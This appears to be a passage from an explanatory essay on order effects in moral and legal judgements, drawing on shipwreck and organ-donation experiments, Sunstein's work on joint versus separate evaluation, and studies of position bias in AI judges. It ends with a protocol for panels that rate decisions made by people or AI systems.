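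The shipwreck ratings pass the simplest version of the test, which requires only that two cases keep the same ranking. On average, people rated the captain's killers as more reasonable than the apprentice's killers in either position. Sunstein and colleagues expected judgements of similar harms to be coherent in this sense. But a consistent ranking doesn't help a defendant who is convicted because of the order of the trials.

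In his response, *Problematic perhaps, but not irrational*, Kelman agreed that people evaluate something differently depending on what else they consider, but rejected the conclusion that this makes them irrational. Sunstein, Kahneman and colleagues note in their reply to critics, *Is Incoherence Outrageous?*, that he also argued that people may often judge better without a wider perspective. For example, a juror who has just considered a fatal accident may give too little weight to a broken leg.

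Sunstein (2018), in *On Preferring A to B, While Also Preferring B to A*, says that when people's preferences reverse between seeing options alone and seeing them together, we cannot tell from the reversal which way of judging to trust. He explains that some features are hard to assess without a comparison, so people give them too little weight when they see one option alone. But seeing options together can also mislead. A shopper might pay extra for a difference between two televisions that she would never notice at home.

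The choice should therefore depend on what the evaluator wants to know. First-position judgements better predict how people will react to a decision they see on its own, which is how juries see most defendants and how many users see an AI system's decision. Comparing cases is better for deciding whether two defendants deserve different treatment.

### Testing whether people learned something

One way to test for learning is to let people revise their first verdict. Jurors who read both cases end up with the same information, whichever case they read first. If people learn from the captain case that the apprentice's killers behaved worse than they first thought, those who judged the apprentice case first should want to lower its rating. Based on the figures from the first shipwreck experiment, their average should fall from 51.5 to about 36.

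If participants kept their original ratings when given the chance to revise them, people with the same information would still disagree because of the order in which they received it. This would be a genuine ordering effect in Horne and Livengood's sense. Troop and Lagnado did not ask for revised ratings, although an extra page at the end of the survey would have been enough.

The test has two weaknesses. People may stick with their first answer to avoid looking inconsistent, so another group should read both cases before judging either. Changing a verdict also doesn't prove that the new one is better. If the captain case makes the apprentice's killers look worse merely by contrast, people may lower their first rating for the same reason. So the test is more useful for ruling out learning than for confirming it.

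If the earlier case changes verdicts by teaching people something, telling them the lesson directly should have the same effect. Attempts to do this with speeches, discussion and the story of the *Essex* changed verdicts very little. This is some evidence against the learning explanation, although many participants may have missed the lesson.

A third sign of learning would be that the change lasts. Horne and Livengood describe an experiment in which people rated their agreement with several moral beliefs, later judged a mixture of dilemmas, and then rated their beliefs again. One was the Transplant dilemma, about killing a healthy person to save five patients. Horne, Derek Powell and John Hummel published the work in 2015 as *A single counterexample leads to stable moral belief updating*. It suggests that one case can change a person's principles, but not that the captain case did.

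### One case per person

The simplest remedy is to give each person a single case, so that no earlier case in the study can affect the judgement. One group in the second shipwreck experiment judged only the apprentice case, and 71% of them convicted, the same rate as among people who judged it first of two. Knowing that another case would follow seems to have made little difference to the first verdict.

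The main drawback of having each person judge only one case is that it takes more people. Suppose 100 people judge both cases, and the correlation between their two ratings is 0.5. Comparing each person's two ratings removes some of the variation between lenient and harsh people. If each person judged only one case, estimating the gap between the cases equally precisely would take 400 people, 200 for each case. This is affordable when participants earn less than a pound, but not when they are surgeons or judges.

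An alternative is to let everyone judge several cases but base the main result only on each person's first judgement. For the same precision, this takes as many people as having each person judge one case, but the evaluator can also use the later judgements to measure the order effect. However, the main result leaves out at least half of the ratings, and almost all of them when each person judges many cases.

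First judgements have problems too, because people may not yet know how to use the scale. At least one AI judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, also treated the first item in a queue differently from later ones. An evaluator who wants a practised rater's judgement may prefer to exclude the first item.

### Why random order is not enough

Researchers often randomize the order of cases and average over both positions. This treats the cases fairly in that each comes second equally often, but it does not recover the first-position result. The table shows the gap in mean rating between the more and less sympathetic cases, calculated from the means that Troop and Lagnado published.

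| Pair | Both cases judged first | Both cases judged second | Both positions averaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Captain minus apprentice | 17.8 | 28.2 | 23.0 |
| Multiple sclerosis minus depression | 25.1 | 16.2 | about 20.7 |

Averaging made the moral difference between the two crews look about 5 points larger than it did to people who had judged only one case. It made the difference between the two patients look more than 4 points smaller. The reason is that the averaged gap includes half of the difference between the two order effects:

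averaged gap = first-position gap + ½ × (change in the captain case − change in the apprentice case)

For the shipwrecks, this is 17.8 + ½ × (−4.9 + 15.3), or 23.0. If people had been 10 points harsher on both cases in second place, the two changes would have cancelled and the gap would have stayed at 17.8. The influence of one case on the other cancels only if it moves both ratings by the same amount in the same direction. If the true averages match the published ones, recruiting 10,000 people would only give a more precise estimate of 23.0.

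The true averages may differ somewhat from these figures. The experiments were too small to establish that one case in each pair shifted more than the other, so part of the difference between 17.8 and 23.0 could be due to chance. The general point does not depend on the exact values.

Averaging also changes the ratings of each case, even when it doesn't change the gap. The apprentice case had a mean rating of 51.5 when it came first, but about 43.9 across both positions. When the application from the patient with multiple sclerosis came first, 62% of participants granted it, but across both positions only 100 of 199 (about 50%) did.

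Random order is still useful because it lets evaluators detect an order effect and keeps it from always hurting the same case. For longer queues, Li and Ding recommend a more carefully balanced set of orders called a Williams design, in which every item appears equally often in each position and comes immediately after every other item equally often. With four items, the orders ABDC, BCAD, CDBA and DACB meet both conditions.

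According to Li and Ding, a Williams design can help AI judges identify the best item when the leading items are close in quality. It needs at least as many orders as there are items, so 30 items require at least 30 orders. It spreads out the influence of earlier items but doesn't remove it. With two cases, the design consists of the orders AB and BA, the arrangement that produced the averaged gap of 23.0.

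### Choosing what people see first

Evaluators can also control the comparison by giving everyone the same kind of earlier case. If that case is unrelated, such as the burglary suggested above, they could then see whether people are harsher on anything they judge second. Horne and Livengood mention a study whose control case was a non-moral problem about a coupon. This approach adds one case per participant, and the evaluator has to check that the unrelated case has no influence of its own.

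Evaluators can all read a fixed reference case before judging the target, so that they have at least one comparison in common. Butterfield and Bitter suggest giving members of grand juries and parole boards a standard case before each decision to neutralize the effect of earlier cases. In the extracts that Palo Alto University reproduces, they say researchers should test this before anyone adopts it.

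A shared reference may help jurors by giving them a common starting point. In experiments on brightness, researchers often show people a standard light and tell them what number to give it. Without a standard, one person might rate two lights 10 and 2 while another rates them 40 and 8, although both see the first as five times as bright. Sunstein and colleagues argue that jurors have the same difficulty when they turn their outrage into dollars.

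But whoever chooses the reference may influence the verdict. If every juror judged the captain case before the apprentice case, the data would show no order effect because nobody would have seen another order, but the conviction rate would probably be nearer 87% than 71%. In the experiment on the injured teacher, the real awards that some judges read about had a similar side effect, because they raised awards generally.

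For similar reasons, Sunstein and colleagues oppose showing comparison cases to real juries. Too many cases would overwhelm jurors, any small selection would be arbitrary, and lawyers could choose examples that increased or reduced outrage. They would rather give reviewing judges more power to change awards, as long as the judges make explicit comparisons. They concede that judges share jurors' mental habits and may have biases of their own. An evaluator running a study can reduce the risk of manipulation by choosing the comparison cases before seeing any decisions.

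Another option is to show people both cases before they judge either. This gives everyone the same information and suits questions about which of two decisions is better. It does not show how people would have judged each decision alone, and the damages experiment suggests that those judgements may be very different. The reading order could still matter, so evaluators should vary it.

### Gaps, warnings and corrections

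A gap between cases might weaken the influence of the earlier one. Chicago judges imposed longer sentences after sentencing a murderer, but this effect seemed to fade over about 40 days. No published experiment on paired legal or moral cases seems to have tested this remedy by randomly assigning people gaps of different lengths. Gaps also make studies slower, and some participants will not return. If the first case taught people something useful, a gap that made them forget it would not improve their judgement.

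Warning evaluators takes much less effort. Butterfield and Bitter suggest that telling grand jurors about contrast might be enough to prevent it, but they doubt that awareness will always work and have not tested the idea. The experiment on philosophers gives little reason for optimism, since instructions to reflect carefully did not reduce the order effect. A warning about a specific effect might work better. However, most mock jurors in the first shipwreck experiment denied any influence, and people are unlikely to correct for an influence they don't think they felt. Others might correct too much or in the wrong direction.

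Evaluators can also try to remove the effect statistically by including the previous case or decision as a variable. This works best with many items in many orders. Li and Ding's equation predicted how often AI judges would alternate between acceptance and rejection. However, it treats accepting one proposal as changing the log-odds of accepting the next by the same amount, whatever the next proposal is, so it could not fully describe a pair in which one case is labile and the other stable.

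If a judge accepts a proposal every time, the evaluator can't get a finite estimate of the proposal's quality from the basic equation without assuming that extreme values are unlikely. Li and Ding found that Gemini's decisions depended only on the previous one, while those of GPT-5.4-mini and Claude showed effects from as far as three decisions back. With just two cases, the evaluator can't separate a position effect from the influence of one case on the other without assuming something about how the two effects combine.

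### A protocol for rating decisions

A panel that rates decisions by people or AI systems could follow these steps:

1. Before collecting ratings, decide whether the aim is to judge each decision alone or to compare decisions. This is a choice about the question, so there is nothing to test.
2. If the aim is to judge decisions alone, give each person one decision. The second shipwreck experiment shows that this is practical with online participants. For an AI judge, start a new session for each decision, so that it has no earlier answers to work from. This costs more because the evaluator must supply the instructions again every time, and Li and Ding did not test how well it works.
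3. If people must judge several decisions, give each person a separate random order, or use a Williams design. Researchers have used random orders widely. Li and Ding studied the Williams design for AI judges, but did not try it with people.
4. Start some people with an unrelated case, to measure how much harsher or kinder they are on anything they judge second. Nobody has tried this with the shipwreck cases.
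5. After the last decision, let people revise all their ratings, and keep both the original and revised versions. Troop and Lagnado's experiments did not include this step.
6. Report the results for first judgements, later judgements and all judgements together. If the better-rated system changes, say so instead of reporting only the average. The shipwreck and organ donation data show that these results can differ, although the ranking stayed the same in both.
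7. For long queues, check whether each rating depends on the one before it. Researchers have done this with human annotators and AI judges, but not with people rating the decisions of AI agents.

A panel with little money should prioritize the second and sixth steps, because the second prevents the problem and the sixth costs nothing if the panel has recorded the order. Nobody appears to have tested the whole protocol.
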